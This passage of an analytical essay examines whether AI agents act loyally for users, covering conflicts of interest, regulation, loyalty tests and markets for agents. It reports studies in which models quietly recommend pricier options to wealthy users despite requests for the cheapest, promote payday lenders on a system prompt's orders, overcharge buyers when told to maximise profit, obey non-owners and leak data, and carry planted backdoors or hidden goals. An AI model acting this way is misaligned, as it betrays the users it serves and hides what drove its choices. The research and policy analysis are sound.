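Eight of the 13 models recommended more expensive options to wealthier users in every category with reliable data. The table shows how much higher the average recommended price was for wealthy users than for poorer ones when agents could look up the whole profile:

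| Model | Flight | Insurance, per month |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $198 | $284 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $177 | $217 |
| GPT-5 | $107 | $191 |
| GPT-5.5 | $92 | $122 |
| GPT-5-nano | $13 | $56 |

For doctoral programmes, the largest gap was about $3,800 a year. For flights and insurance, the effect was mainly on wealthy users. Compared with the recommendations of an agent that had no information about Alex, the average recommended flight cost $85 more for wealthy users and $51 less for poorer ones. Recommended insurance cost $172 a month more for wealthy users and $14 a month less for poorer ones.

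Access to a user's inbox was enough to produce a price gap, and the gap could be larger when the agent read a few emails than when it had them all. Claude Opus 4.8 recommended flights that were $248 more expensive for wealthy users after it opened two emails, but only $59 more expensive when it could read the whole inbox. Priyanshu and colleagues suspect that the other messages dilute the effect of the financial ones.

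The study's request for the cheapest option came closest to forbidding the agent to consider wealth, but the study did not test an explicit ban. With this request, the gap between the average flight prices recommended to wealthy and poorer users was only $21 for GPT-5 and $20 for Claude Opus 4.8. Gemini 2.5 Flash still recommended flights averaging $336 to wealthy users and $128 to poorer ones, a gap of $208. The models' responses rarely mentioned that anything besides cost had influenced the recommendations.

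Setting a maximum price worked better than using the word "cheapest" and almost closed the gap in most of the capable models, though not in Gemini 2.5 Flash. Blocking financial information also reduced the flight gaps to less than about $20. But blocking other details could widen a gap. Hiding Alex's employment from GPT-5.5 increased its insurance gap by 40%, from $122 to $171 a month.

Priyanshu and colleagues call this behaviour "adversarial delegation", which is too strong a term for many of their results. A wealthy user may well prefer a better seat, and under agency law, an agent should infer the principal's unstated wishes. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the more expensive recommendations made users worse off when the users had stated no preference. Recommending an expensive ticket to someone who asked for the cheapest is a clear failure. A human agent who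 did this would breach the duty of obedience, and perhaps the duty of care, but would breach the duty of loyalty only if he were serving himself or a third party.

The users were also invented, and each was clearly wealthy or clearly in financial trouble, so the signs of their finances may have been stronger than in a real inbox. The behaviour seems avoidable, since GPT-5-nano found the financial information but made little use of it.

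### Whose instructions come first

The booking site put its request about the sponsored flights in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a business gives a model and that users usually don't see. Maier and colleagues connect the effect to a 2024 proposal by Wallace and co-authors for an "instruction hierarchy", in which models give the system prompt priority over the user's instructions.

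Developers have since published their own rankings. OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, puts OpenAI's rules first, then those of businesses that build on its models, then the user's requests. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, also generally gives a business more trust than a user. It allows the business to restrict what Claude does for users, but not to turn Claude against users' basic interests.

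There are good reasons not to let the user overrule everyone. In the simulation by Lynch and colleagues, the agent's user was the founder who wanted to mislead his investors. Ranking whose instructions take priority can also protect the user from other people. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks testing agents that had email accounts and could run commands on a computer. Some agents followed instructions from people who were not their owners, and some disclosed sensitive information. A dishonest seller could easily take over an agent that obeyed whoever had written to it last.

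In government, the user may be an official who wants to break the law. Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman, writing for an American think tank, argue that AI systems used in government should be loyal to the law and the Constitution above any member of the executive branch. They worry that the executive branch could use its power as a customer and regulator of AI companies to press them to build systems that are secretly loyal to it.

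These arguments support giving some rules priority over the user, but not a company's sales targets. If instructions are ranked only by who wrote them, "refuse to help with fraud" and "favour our partner airlines" can get the same priority, because both may appear in the same system prompt. Anthropic's limit on what businesses may ask is better in this respect, since it depends on the instruction's effect on the user.

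A written limit is useful only if the model keeps to it. In another experiment, the system prompt asked models to promote payday lenders, which make short-term loans at very high interest, and the user described financial distress. Maier and colleagues report that GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o promoted the lenders in all 200 trials, and the open models did so in 958 of 1,000. They counted any reply that mentioned a lender as promotion, even if it was a warning. After checking 30 replies, they estimated that counting warnings inflated the figures by less than 2%, but 30 is too few to establish so low a rate. Wu and colleagues found a rate of 71% for GPT-5.1, so the problem is not limited to the oldest models.

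### Five ways to make agents more loyal

The Open Markets Institute's *Who Do AI Agents Work For?* describes a report in which Sally Hubbard argues that policymakers can either require AI agents to work for their users or make sure users understand when an agent is working for a company.

The second option relies on disclosure, which people may ignore. In the book experiment, a warning and labels reduced the choice of sponsored books by 5.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports a similar result for a chatbot that flattered its users. The 2,610 participants saw either no label or one of three labels, one of which warned that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. The labels changed what participants thought of the chatbot but not its influence on them.

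But those labels gave people little information to act on. A prompt that read "This seller charges $450 and pays us $30. Another charges $425" would show the user what her choice costs and come closer to the disclosure that agency law requires for valid consent. The book experiment did not test this kind of disclosure, because the sponsored books were not worse deals.

A duty of confidentiality would stop the agent from revealing what the user can afford, or from using that information for another purpose. However, *When Agents Shop for You* (Alavi and Nozari, 2026) points out that a buyer's agent carries a description of the user's identity and preferences, and a seller may be able to infer from the agent's behaviour how much she would pay, even if it never discloses a figure. Removing every clue would make a personal agent much less useful. But many jobs need very little information. An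 agent can book a flight with the dates, the destination and a maximum price, without reading its user's investment statements.

Lawmakers could also create a rebuttable presumption of disloyalty. If an agent bought from a seller that had paid the agent's supplier, and a comparable offer was cheaper, a court would presume that the payment had influenced the choice unless the supplier proved otherwise. Similarly, when a client makes a large gift to her solicitor, English courts presume undue influence unless the solicitor shows that the client decided freely.

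The supplier could object that it would have to defend many innocent choices, since the $450 seller might deliver sooner or accept returns. But it can explain those choices much more easily than the user can, because it has the logs and can rerun the job without the payment. A bigger weakness is that nobody will sue over $25, so the presumption would need a regulator or group claims to enforce it.

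A broader solution is to impose fiduciary duties on the companies that provide agents. In 2020, Aguirre and co-authors proposed the term "AI loyalty" for systems designed to minimise conflicts of interest, make them visible and put users first. Benthall and Shekman's *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (2023) turns the legal duty into a design procedure: the designer identifies the system's principals and their best interests, then builds the system to serve them. The Information Law Institute's *AI and Accountability* describes work at New York University on how to verify that AI systems comply with such duties.

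Companies may reply that their models are too complex for anyone to specify or guarantee loyalty. The Capitol Forum's *An Old Fix for a New Kind of Salesman* argues that if a company cannot ensure that its agents act in good faith, that is a reason not to deploy them rather than a reason not to regulate them. The argument is convincing for conflicts that the company creates itself, because it can refuse a commission or delete a line from the system prompt without understanding how its model works. It goes too far if it covers every unexpected failure, since human fiduciaries make mistakes too. A bias that emerged from training would be harder to remove, but the law could reasonably require the company to test for it and correct what it finds.

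Finally, the law could require that only users pay for agents. This would remove commissions, but it could make agents too expensive for some people. Suppose commissions cost a user $25 on each of four purchases a year, while an agent without commissions costs $10 a month. She would pay $120 a year for that agent to avoid losing $100. Other conflicts would also remain, since a developer that charges users for a coding agent can still gain if the agent chooses the developer's own models.

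One answer to the problem of cost is to let sellers pay commissions but require the company to pass them on to the user in full. The $450 seller's $30 commission would then reduce the user's price to $420, making that seller the right choice. The company would have no reason to prefer either seller, but it would need another way to charge for its service.

### How to test an agent for loyalty

The most direct test would give an agent the same shopping task many times and change only whether one seller has a payment deal with the developer. The deal would be in place for a randomly chosen half of the runs. If the agent bought from that seller more often with the deal, and the user got nothing in return, the deal would have influenced it. This separates disloyalty from incompetence, because an agent that shops badly should do so equally often with and without the deal.

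Detecting a small effect takes many runs. If the agent chose the seller 50% of the time without a deal and 55% with one, a tester would need about 1,600 runs with the deal and 1,600 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Software can easily do that many. The tester should use the product that customers use, including its search tool and default settings, because the Claude model chose very differently inside and outside Claude Code. She should also compare the agent's choice with offers she finds independently, or she will miss sellers that the search tool leaves out.

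A second test would vary the user's apparent wealth. If she asks for the cheapest suitable flight, a loyal and obedient agent should recommend the same flight whether her inbox suggests that she is rich or poor.

An agent could pass both tests and still have a hidden loyalty that appears only in certain circumstances. Dillingham and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained models to write normal code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security weaknesses when told it was 2024. In another study they describe, auditors tried to find a goal that researchers had planted in a model. The auditors who could examine the model's parameters and training data found it, but the team that could only question the model did not.

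Outside testers usually have only that limited access, and they cannot switch a company's commercial deals on and off. Regulators could require companies to give auditors the start and end dates of these deals and logs of what their agents bought. A sudden rise in purchases from a seller in the week it started paying the company would be good evidence of disloyalty, provided the seller's prices and products had not changed then too.

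## Do AI agents lessen the conflicts of interest of human intermediaries?

An AI agent that favours a paying seller may still serve its user better than the person she would otherwise have hired, who may have conflicts of interest too. Estate agents and some financial advisers earn commissions, lawyers often bill by the hour, and managers spend shareholders' money. To judge whether AI agents reduce agency costs, one has to compare them with these people rather than with a perfectly loyal agent.

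### What the conflict costs home sellers

An estate agent does much of the work of a longer sale but receives little of the higher price it may bring. Suppose she keeps 1.5% of the price. If her client holds out for another $10,000, she earns an extra $150, whereas she would keep the whole $10,000 if the home were her own. The $150 may not be worth two more weekends of viewings, so she has a reason to recommend the first decent offer.

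Levitt and Syverson (2008), in *Market Distortions When Agents Are Better Informed*, compared homes that estate agents sold for themselves with homes they sold for clients. After controlling for recorded differences between the houses, the agents' own homes sold for 3.7% more and stayed on the market 9.5 days longer. The gap was wider where agents had a bigger information advantage over their clients.

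On a $300,000 house, 3.7% is $11,100, or nearly $1,170 for each extra day. Few sellers would pay that much to sell a day sooner. Some of the gap may come from factors missing from the data, such as how well agents look after their own houses, so $11,100 could overstate the cost of the conflict. But better upkeep would not obviously explain why the gap is wider where clients know less.

### Who uses the AI

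Software needs no commission and can read a valuation or a contract very cheaply. It can also tell a client what similar houses have sold for, which makes her harder to rush into a sale. If she loses the $11,100 partly because she lacks this information, the software should help.

But replacing a human intermediary with an AI agent could also move the conflict of interest to the company behind the agent, as happened when flight-booking assistants recommended sponsored airlines. A human adviser could use AI to make his sales pitch more persuasive, or to finish a job in an hour and charge for a day. A client who uses AI to monitor her adviser also has to monitor the AI.

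The balance should depend on who uses the AI and for what:

| Arrangement | Likely savings | Likely new costs |
|---|---|---|
| AI replaces the intermediary | The client pays no commission and avoids the intermediary's bias | She must watch for the AI company's interests and for errors a professional would have caught |
| AI assists the intermediary | The work is faster or better, if he passes on the gain | He can keep the saved time, persuade her more effectively and hide how little he did |
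| AI checks the intermediary for the client | She knows more, so he can exploit her ignorance less | She pays for two agents, and may reject good advice when the AI is wrong |

Agency theory predicts the smallest improvement when AI assists the intermediary, because he still earns the same commission. Using AI to check his advice should be worthwhile when the conflict is expensive. If a second opinion costs the home seller $500 in fees and time, she breaks even when it recovers about 5% of the $11,100. Replacing him with AI could save more, but only if the AI is competent and the company behind it has no stake in the sale.

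### AI in place of an adviser or a lawyer

About half of the people surveyed for *AI Financial Advice* (2026) use language models for financial advice. The models' advice broadly agreed with life-cycle theory, economists' account of how people should save and invest as they age. The paper suggests that AI could help people avoid human advisers' conflicts of interest, but leaves the comparison with human advisers to future research.

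Advice that is free of commissions can still suit the client badly. *Same Person, Different Advice* (2026) gave seven models the profiles of 800 real households and changed only each client's answer to a question about risk. The recommended share of stocks swung with that answer, although 41% of households in a US panel gave a different answer two years later. Warning the models that the answer was unreliable made some of them more consistent, but it also moved their advice to cautious clients towards a generic portfolio. For clients unwilling to take any risk, the recommended share of stocks rose from 4% to 22%. This residual loss involves no conflict of interest, and an honest human adviser who relied on the same question could cause it too.

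Clients may not notice such losses. *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues, 2025) reports a laboratory study of 64 people in which AI advisers often matched human advisers at learning what a client wanted, but could struggle when the client's wishes conflicted. The quality of the advice seemed to make little difference to participants, who were more satisfied with an outgoing AI persona that gave worse advice. A company that wanted satisfied customers might therefore choose that persona without intending to mislead anyone.

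A company that does intend to steer its clients would have considerable influence. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, asked 400 South Korean employees to invest a hypothetical pension balance, then showed each either an aggressive or a conservative AI recommendation. About 37% of the difference between the two recommendations carried over into the final portfolios. Adding a short reason for the recommendation had no detectable effect. At a rate of 37%, a company that raised its recommended share of stocks by ten percentage points would raise its clients' actual share by nearly four, though people might be more careful with their real pensions.

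None of these studies compares what clients end up with under an AI adviser and under a human adviser who earns commission.

In law, the evidence is about how many people go without a lawyer. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, examined more than 4.5 million US federal civil cases. The share of cases in which people represented themselves rose from a long-run average of 11% to 16.8% in fiscal year 2025. The increase was concentrated in cases that need formulaic documents, where one would expect AI to replace a lawyer most easily. Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, found a similar rise and looked for signs of AI drafting in complaints about civil rights and other statutory claims. About 13.9% of recent complaints showed such signs, after subtracting the rate of false alarms in older complaints. First-time filers wrote a disproportionate share of the complaints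 that showed signs of AI drafting.

Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that Shah and Levy cannot prove that AI caused the increase in self-represented filings. MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success* reports a rival explanation, that rising debt and defaults sent more people to court. Self-represented filings also grew by nearly 13% between 2007 and 2013, around the Great Recession. But The Decoder puts them at 41,490 in fiscal 2025, almost double the average before AI, a much larger rise that economic hardship alone seems unlikely to explain.

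Even if AI caused the whole increase, these figures would not show that it lowered agency costs. Many of these plaintiffs might not have sued without AI, in which case it did not replace a lawyer. For plaintiffs who would otherwise have hired a lawyer, nobody has measured what the lawyer would have charged or whether they would have done better with one.

### AI in the intermediary's hands

*Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) describes AI Realtor, a system that writes advertisements for homes. Readers rated its advertisements as more persuasive than those of professional estate agents, and the facts in them were about as accurate. This could help a seller whose estate agent uses the system, but the system does not give the estate agent any more reason to wait for a better offer. No study seems to have repeated Levitt and Syverson's comparison for estate agents who use AI.

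If AI cuts a ten-hour legal review to four hours, an honest firm that bills by the hour loses six hours of fees unless it changes how it charges. In a 2025 survey by the Association of Corporate Counsel, nearly 60% of in-house lawyers had seen no noticeable savings from their outside law firms' use of AI. The most common explanation was that it was too early, but 58% also said that firms had not adjusted their prices. Bloomberg Law's *In-House Lawyers’ Use of Gen AI More Than Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that the survey covered 657 people in 30 countries.

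Everlaw, the software company that co-produced the survey, reports that 59% of respondents did not know whether their law firms used AI on their cases. Those respondents can hardly tell whether their firms kept the savings, so the survey is better evidence of hidden information than of overcharging.

*From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025) shows more directly what can happen when an expert controls the AI. Its experiment with paid participants set up markets in which each buyer had either a big or a small problem and only the expert knew which. A cheap treatment solved small problems and an expensive one solved both. The expert could charge the higher price for the cheap treatment, and a buyer with a big problem would then pay for a treatment that didn't solve it.

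Most human experts were honest even though they could have earned more by cheating. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaced them and was told to maximise the expert's income, it always chose the cheap treatment and charged the higher price. The combined income of four buyers fell from 7.4 to 3.6, while the experts' income rose from 3.2 to 5.2. The buyers would have received 6.4 if they had stayed out of the market. Requiring experts to solve the buyer's problem made the AI market as efficient as the human one, though the experts usually kept more of the gains.

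Erlei then let human experts choose the AI's instructions, which could also tell it to consider the buyer's income. When buyers could read the instructions, the market produced 74% of its potential income, compared with 52% when they could not. The share of buyers who chose an AI with selfish instructions fell from 53% to 11%.

Readable instructions are a form of bonding that a human adviser cannot offer, because clients cannot read his motives. But experts in the experiment earned the most when the AI had selfish instructions that buyers could not see, so many experts would not disclose their instructions voluntarily. Buyers in the experiment could also trust that the instructions they saw were the real ones, whereas clients outside the laboratory would need an auditor to confirm this.

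### Employees who use AI without saying so

Employees are also agents, and they may delegate their work to AI without telling their managers. In January 2024, a Hamburg labour court considered the case of an employer that let staff use ChatGPT through personal accounts. The court held that the employer was not monitoring staff, because it did not know who used ChatGPT, when or how much. This lack of information protects employees' privacy but leaves the employer unable to judge the risks.

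*GPT Adoption and the Impact of Disclosure Policies* (Yang, Restrepo Amariles and colleagues, 2025) tested what managers can detect. Two junior analysts wrote four research briefs for invented clients, then revised each one with ChatGPT. Ninety-two managers at a consulting firm rated both versions of one or two briefs, and 43 of them knew which version involved ChatGPT.

The other managers could not tell which briefs had used AI. They suspected it in 78% of the briefs that had and 73% of those that had not. They also rated the ChatGPT versions about 0.4 points higher on a seven-point scale, though part of that gain may come from the extra round of editing, since the analysts had revised finished briefs.

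Managers who knew ChatGPT had been used estimated that those versions had taken roughly a quarter fewer hours than the originals, when in fact they had taken longer. An analyst therefore does best by using AI and not disclosing it. She gets the better rating and full credit for her effort, while the firm bears the risk of invented facts or leaked client secrets.

Requiring analysts to disclose their AI use would inform managers but would not remove the analysts' reason to hide it. To remove that reason, the firm would have to reward good work regardless of how many hours it took. Even then, managers would need a way to verify what analysts told them. In the experiment, managers who had been told that a brief involved no AI still suspected AI use 44% of the time.

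### Managers and shareholders

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* points out that AI agents have no desire for leisure, perquisites or empire-building, the classic reasons why managers waste shareholders' money. A company that replaced layers of middle managers with AI agents might therefore avoid some of the agency costs that accumulate from one level to the next.

The executives at the top would still have those tastes, and they would choose the AI agents' goals. A chief executive who wants to buy a rival just to run a bigger company could have AI agents produce a hundred pages of supporting analysis. Shareholders could use AI to look for flaws in it, but they could examine only the information that the company gives them. Pai also warns in *Don't be naive, Agentic AI won't eliminate agency costs* that AI agents may stray from their objectives. No experiment or field study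 seems to have measured whether AI agents raise or lower the costs that shareholders bear.

### AI that checks the expert

The best field evidence on checking comes from a trial at a large public hospital in China. In June 2025, Chen, Li and colleagues randomly offered some patients a chatbot before they saw a doctor (*Directional AI Advice*, 2026). The trial covered more than 10,000 visits, and only 17% of those offered the chatbot used it.

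Even so, the offer reduced the share of visits that ended in a prescription by 4.6 percentage points, from about 87%, and raised the share with a diagnostic test by 2.7 points, from about 23%. Total spending did not change detectably. Prescriptions of traditional Chinese medicine fell more among doctors who had prescribed it most, which is consistent with the chatbot curbing excessive prescribing.

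However, the chatbot had its own bias. It recommended tests without reservation 94.5% of the time, but attached warnings to most mentions of medication. Chen and colleagues attribute this to developers' fear of lawsuits, since a developer may be liable for a harmful drug recommendation but pays nothing for an unnecessary test. Some of the caution is also medically sound, especially about antibiotics. The researchers could not establish whether patients were better off overall.

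Patients with access to the chatbot were also less satisfied with their visit and less inclined to follow the doctor's advice. If the advice was good, this distrust adds to the residual loss.

The doctors' pay did not depend on drug sales, so the trial did not test a conflict over commission. The effects were concentrated among doctors who said they were open to patients' views. An adviser who profits from ignoring his client's questions may be less open, so the same chatbot might have less effect on him.

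A client could also leave the checking entirely to an AI agent. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) simulates this with GPT-5.1 as both buyers and experts, in a market like Erlei's. Suppose the cheap treatment costs the expert 2 and sells for 4, while the expensive one costs 6 and sells for 7. The expert earns 2 on the cheap one and 1 on the expensive one, so he has a reason to sell the cheap one even when it won't work. A buyer who knows the costs can work this out before choosing an expert.

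The AI buyers mostly looked for low prices. Over 16 rounds they did not push the experts towards honesty, and cheating continued unless the experts were instructed to care about others' income. A client who relied on such an agent would pay for a check that gave little protection. Prompting the agent to compare the expert's profit on each option might work better, but the study did not test this.

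### A comparison that would settle the question

Researchers could extend Levitt and Syverson's method by randomly offering home sellers four kinds of help: an estate agent, an estate agent who uses AI, an estate agent plus an independent AI adviser, or an AI agent alone. Estate agents' sales of their own homes in the same months would show what a fully motivated expert can achieve. If sale prices typically differ by 15% from what the homes' features predict, about 1,000 sales in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a halving of the 3.7% gap.

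Besides the sale price, the researchers would have to record fees, the hours each seller spent supervising her agents, and the cost of mistakes, such as a sale that collapsed over a faulty document. They should also randomly vary whether the AI's supplier earns a commission on the sale. If sellers were better off only when the supplier earned no commission, the conflict of interest would have moved from the estate agent to the supplier.

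## Can buyers tell good AI agents from bad ones?

A home seller who wants software to check her estate agent has to choose among products that all claim to do the job. A confident report from a bad product can look just like one from a good product, and the supplier usually knows better than she does which kind it is selling. Akerlof described this problem, known as adverse selection, in the used-car market.

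### Why good suppliers might leave

Suppose good AI agents are worth 100 to a buyer and cost 70 to supply, while bad ones are worth 20 and cost 10. Half of the agents on sale are bad. A buyer who can't tell them apart gets 60 on average, so she will pay at most 60. Good suppliers would lose 10 on every sale, so they leave. Once buyers realise that only bad agents remain, they pay no more than 20. Each good agent that goes unsold is a loss of 30, the difference between its value and its cost.

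Good suppliers could stay if at least 62.5% of the agents were good, because the average agent would then be worth 70 or more.

*Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (Mittal, 2026) applies Akerlof's model to AI agents that hire other agents. Suppliers list their agents and tools in standard formats, such as the Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent, which describe how other programs can call them. Neither format has a field for how often the results are correct or for evidence of that accuracy, so a reliable agent and an unreliable one can publish the same listing. Errors also build up when agents pass work along. If three agents in a chain are each right 85% of the time, and their errors are independent, the final result is right only about 61% of the time.

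Mittal concludes that suppliers in such a market will stop investing in reliability. The argument is theoretical, with no new measurements. It fits an open directory of unknown agents better than it fits a well-known developer's product, which buyers can try for a month and read about in the press.

### A warranty that bad suppliers can't afford

A good supplier can prove its quality by offering a warranty that would be too expensive for a bad one. Suppose good agents fail on 5% of jobs and cost 70 per job to supply, while bad agents fail on 50% and cost 10. If a supplier charges 100 per job and promises to pay the buyer W when the agent fails, a good supplier earns 100 − 70 − 0.05W per job on average, and a bad one earns 100 − 10 − 0.5W. The bad supplier could instead admit that its agents are bad, charge 20 without a warranty and earn 10.

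| Payment on failure (W) | Good supplier earns | Bad supplier posing as good earns | Bad supplier selling openly earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 90 | 10 |
| 100 | 25 | 40 | 10 |
| 200 | 20 | −10 | 10 |

With a warranty payment W of 200, the good supplier still makes a profit. The bad supplier would lose money by posing as good, so it does better selling its agent openly as a bad one for 20. A buyer can then recognise a good agent by its warranty, without testing it. At a price of 100, any warranty payment between 160 and 600 would have this effect.

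A money-back guarantee is too small to deter a bad supplier from posing as a good one. With W at 100, the bad supplier earns 40 by doing so, four times what it would earn honestly.

### When the warranty stops working

A supplier's customers may all be using copies of the same model, so their agents may fail together. If a good supplier has 1,000 customers and their agents fail independently, it can expect about 50 failures and will rarely see more than 80, so a reserve of 16,000 is nearly always enough. If the failures instead come from a shared fault with a 5% chance of affecting every customer at once, the average cost is the same. But when the fault occurs, the supplier owes 200,000, twice its total revenue, and can't pay all the warranty claims.

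Shared faults also make fraud profitable again. For example, if a bad supplier has no assets beyond its revenue and its agents are equally likely to all work or all fail, it keeps 90 per customer if they work and nothing if they fail. It therefore averages 45 per customer by posing as good. A court would have to be able to collect at least 160 per customer to deter it.

Even partly correlated failures can cause trouble. Mittal points out that agents with the same training data and prompts tend to fail on the same inputs, so a second agent's opinion may add little. Google DeepMind researchers have a similar worry about a "cognitive monoculture" of agents built on a few models, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind suggests AI should occasionally assign humans busywork*.

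Failures also depend on the buyer. If failures explain the whole gap in value between good and bad agents, each one costs her about 178, because 45 extra failures in 100 jobs reduce the average value by 80. A warranty that paid 200 would leave her better off when the agent failed than when it succeeded, and one that paid 160 would leave her with a loss of only 18. If she spent time worth 5 to her on writing clearer instructions, she might cut the failure rate from 10% to 5%. Without a warranty, this would reduce her expected loss from failures by about 9, so it would be worth her time. With a warranty of 160, it would reduce that loss by only about 1, so she wouldn't bother.

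The supplier could refuse to pay for failures caused by poor instructions, but then the two sides would have to agree on the cause. If a bad supplier managed to blame its customers for half of its failures, its expected payments under the 200 warranty would fall from 100 to 50, and it would earn 40 by posing as good.

Gabison and Xian discuss the principle that whoever can prevent a loss most cheaply should bear it. For defects in the model, that is usually the supplier, because buyers can rarely find or repair them. But a supplier can't anticipate every way buyers will use its agent. This suggests a warranty that covers specified kinds of job and includes standard instructions that an outside tester can rerun.

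If an update raised a good agent's failure rate from 5% to 15%, the supplier's expected warranty payments would rise from 10 to 30 and eliminate its profit. The supplier therefore has a strong reason to test updates before releasing them. But if another company develops the underlying model, the supplier may have to pay for a change it didn't choose, so it may offer only a short warranty.

### Reputation needs a lasting name

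Reputation can partly replace a warranty, because a supplier that cheats loses future business. Suppose a supplier earns 20 a month from its reputation and expects to keep trading for 24 months. It could make 200 once by taking payment for worthless work. If cheating ended its business, it would lose 480, so it stays honest. If it could return under a new name and recover its old income after three months without sales, it would lose only 60, so cheating would be profitable.

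In *Tempting the Agent*, Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026) model this choice formally. Reputation alone keeps an agent honest only when the business it would lose, plus the cost of starting again, outweighs the gain from cheating once. A better reputation gives the agent more to lose, but customers also trust it with more money, so it has more to steal.

Gatta and colleagues consider requiring the supplier to put up a stake that it forfeits for misconduct. In the example above, a stake of more than 140 would restore the incentive to be honest. But honest suppliers would have to lock up the same amount, and Gatta and colleagues warn that this cost can affect how much effort those suppliers put into their work.

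ERC-8004, a standard proposed in 2025 for the Ethereum blockchain, sets up public registers of agents' identities and reputations. The registers can show an agent's record, but they don't necessarily reveal who controls the agent or stop that person from creating another. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib propose registered corporations that would tie a name to identifiable owners.

In *Agent Bazaar*, Karten, Crow and Jin (2026) simulated a used-car market with AI buyers and twelve seller accounts, several of them controlled by one dishonest seller. Whenever one of these accounts' ratings fell below 0.3 out of 1, the seller replaced the account with a new one rated 0.8. Three dishonest accounts received less than 5% of sales revenue, while nine received between 10% and 17%, depending on which model the buyers ran on.

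The buyers therefore avoided most of the fraud, but they also made fewer purchases. Bids fell from about ten per round to six as the number of dishonest accounts rose from three to nine, the kind of lost trade that Akerlof's model predicts. Honest sellers kept nearly perfect ratings while the dishonest accounts fell to between 0.4 and 0.5, but the buyers didn't use this difference consistently. In one setting, telling the buyers to check prices and ratings more sceptically cut the dishonest accounts' share of revenue by about 30%. Karten and colleagues ran each setting only three times, so the exact figures are uncertain.

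The simulated buyers also wrote their own reviews. Outside a simulation, a seller that can easily create accounts can use them to pose as customers and praise its work. Platforms could count only reviews of paid jobs, but a seller could use a fake account to pay itself and lose little more than the platform's fee.

An honest rating can also go out of date, because after an update the old reviews describe a version that is no longer on sale. Mittal proposes that earlier evidence expire whenever the model changes. This protects buyers, but a good supplier has to rebuild its record after every improvement, and the rule works only if someone notices the change.

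Simulations give mixed evidence on whether AI buyers would respond to reputation. In Erlei and Meub's simulated expert markets, buyers who could recognise an expert from earlier rounds were often cheated slightly less, but the effect was inconsistent. Each buyer could see only its own past dealings, so a public rating might work better.

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) found that buying agents in a simulated market of restaurants and contractors strongly favoured the first proposal they received. This made a fast reply 10 to 30 times as advantageous as better quality. If buyers' agents choose this way, a supplier would gain more by spending on a faster server than on reducing mistakes. Google DeepMind's delegation framework, which includes reputation checks in open marketplaces, would need buying agents that wait and compare proposals.

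### Whether buyers get the model they paid for

A buyer who has found a good agent still has to trust the company that runs it. Suppose that company charges for the good agent but secretly uses the bad one for a tenth of the jobs. On each of those jobs, the company saves 60 and the buyer loses 80 in value on average. She would find this hard to detect, because even the good agent sometimes fails.

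The clearest evidence of substitution comes from unofficial resellers of access to well-known models. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, found 17 such services in the code behind 187 research papers. Individuals who did not clearly identify themselves ran 15 of them. The researchers tested 24 model connections from three services by comparing the models' answers with the distinctive patterns of known models, and 11 failed. On medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.82% correctly through Google's own service and about 37% through the resellers.

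Zhang and colleagues note that a failed test doesn't prove what the seller intended, and they don't extend the results to the other 14 services. The figures also can't show how often established cloud companies substitute models. Those companies have reputations, contracts and assets to lose, so the theory predicts that they cheat less.

Audits of other providers often find differences that have innocent explanations. *DiFR* (2025) compared several companies' versions of Llama 3.1 8B with a reference copy and found substantial variation. One version was close to the reduced-precision copy that its provider had advertised. The others could have been worse, or could only have formatted the text differently. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) traced one discrepancy to a missing space at the start of the output.

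Deliberate substitution is hard to detect. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained software to distinguish text written by four models from text written by cheaper, lower-precision copies. The software was right about half the time, no better than guessing. Models asked about their own size or precision answered correctly less than 5% of the time. A provider can also mix answers from the genuine model with answers from a substitute. According to *API-TAIL* (2026), tests that allow for the different settings honest providers use can have no power to detect, from 200 requests, that 10% of answers come from a substitute.

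Buyers can't rely on published benchmark scores to tell good agents from bad ones. A provider that recognises the test questions can send them to the genuine model and everything else to a cheaper one. Even without cheating, the wrong benchmark can miss a difference that matters. *Ventor-QTest* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) measured how far seven hosted versions of DeepSeek models departed from a trusted copy. The departures had little detectable relation to accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions. But on Terminal-Bench, which tests multi-step computer tasks, versions with large occasional departures did worse as the tasks made heavier use of the model. Seven versions are too few to establish the cause, though the result suggests that buyers who need an agent for long tasks should check its results on similar tasks.

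Cai and colleagues suggest running models on secure hardware that can certify which model is running. This would be stronger evidence than the text of the answers, but providers would have to adopt it. The warranty is another solution, because it makes substitution expensive even if nobody detects it. In the example, each substituted job saves the provider 60 but raises its expected warranty payments by 90, provided it pays for every failure.

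### What suppliers currently promise

Few of these incentives exist if the contract frees the supplier from compensating the customer for bad work, and disclaimers like those Desai and Riedl expect would weaken them. Some contracts also cap what the supplier owes at the fees the customer has paid. Such a cap reduces a warranty of 200 to a refund, which bad suppliers can afford to offer.

Refunds can keep good suppliers in business even when buyers can't tell which agents are good. A buyer who picks an agent at random would get her money back 27.5% of the time, so she would pay up to about 83 instead of 60. At that price, a good supplier would receive about 79 after refunds, enough to cover its costs of 70. Good suppliers lose this protection when contracts offer no remedy.

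Suppliers accept some liability. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) cites indemnities that AI companies give their customers, including one from Microsoft in 2023. Microsoft's indemnity covers copyright claims, so it gives customers little information about whether an agent will book the right flight.

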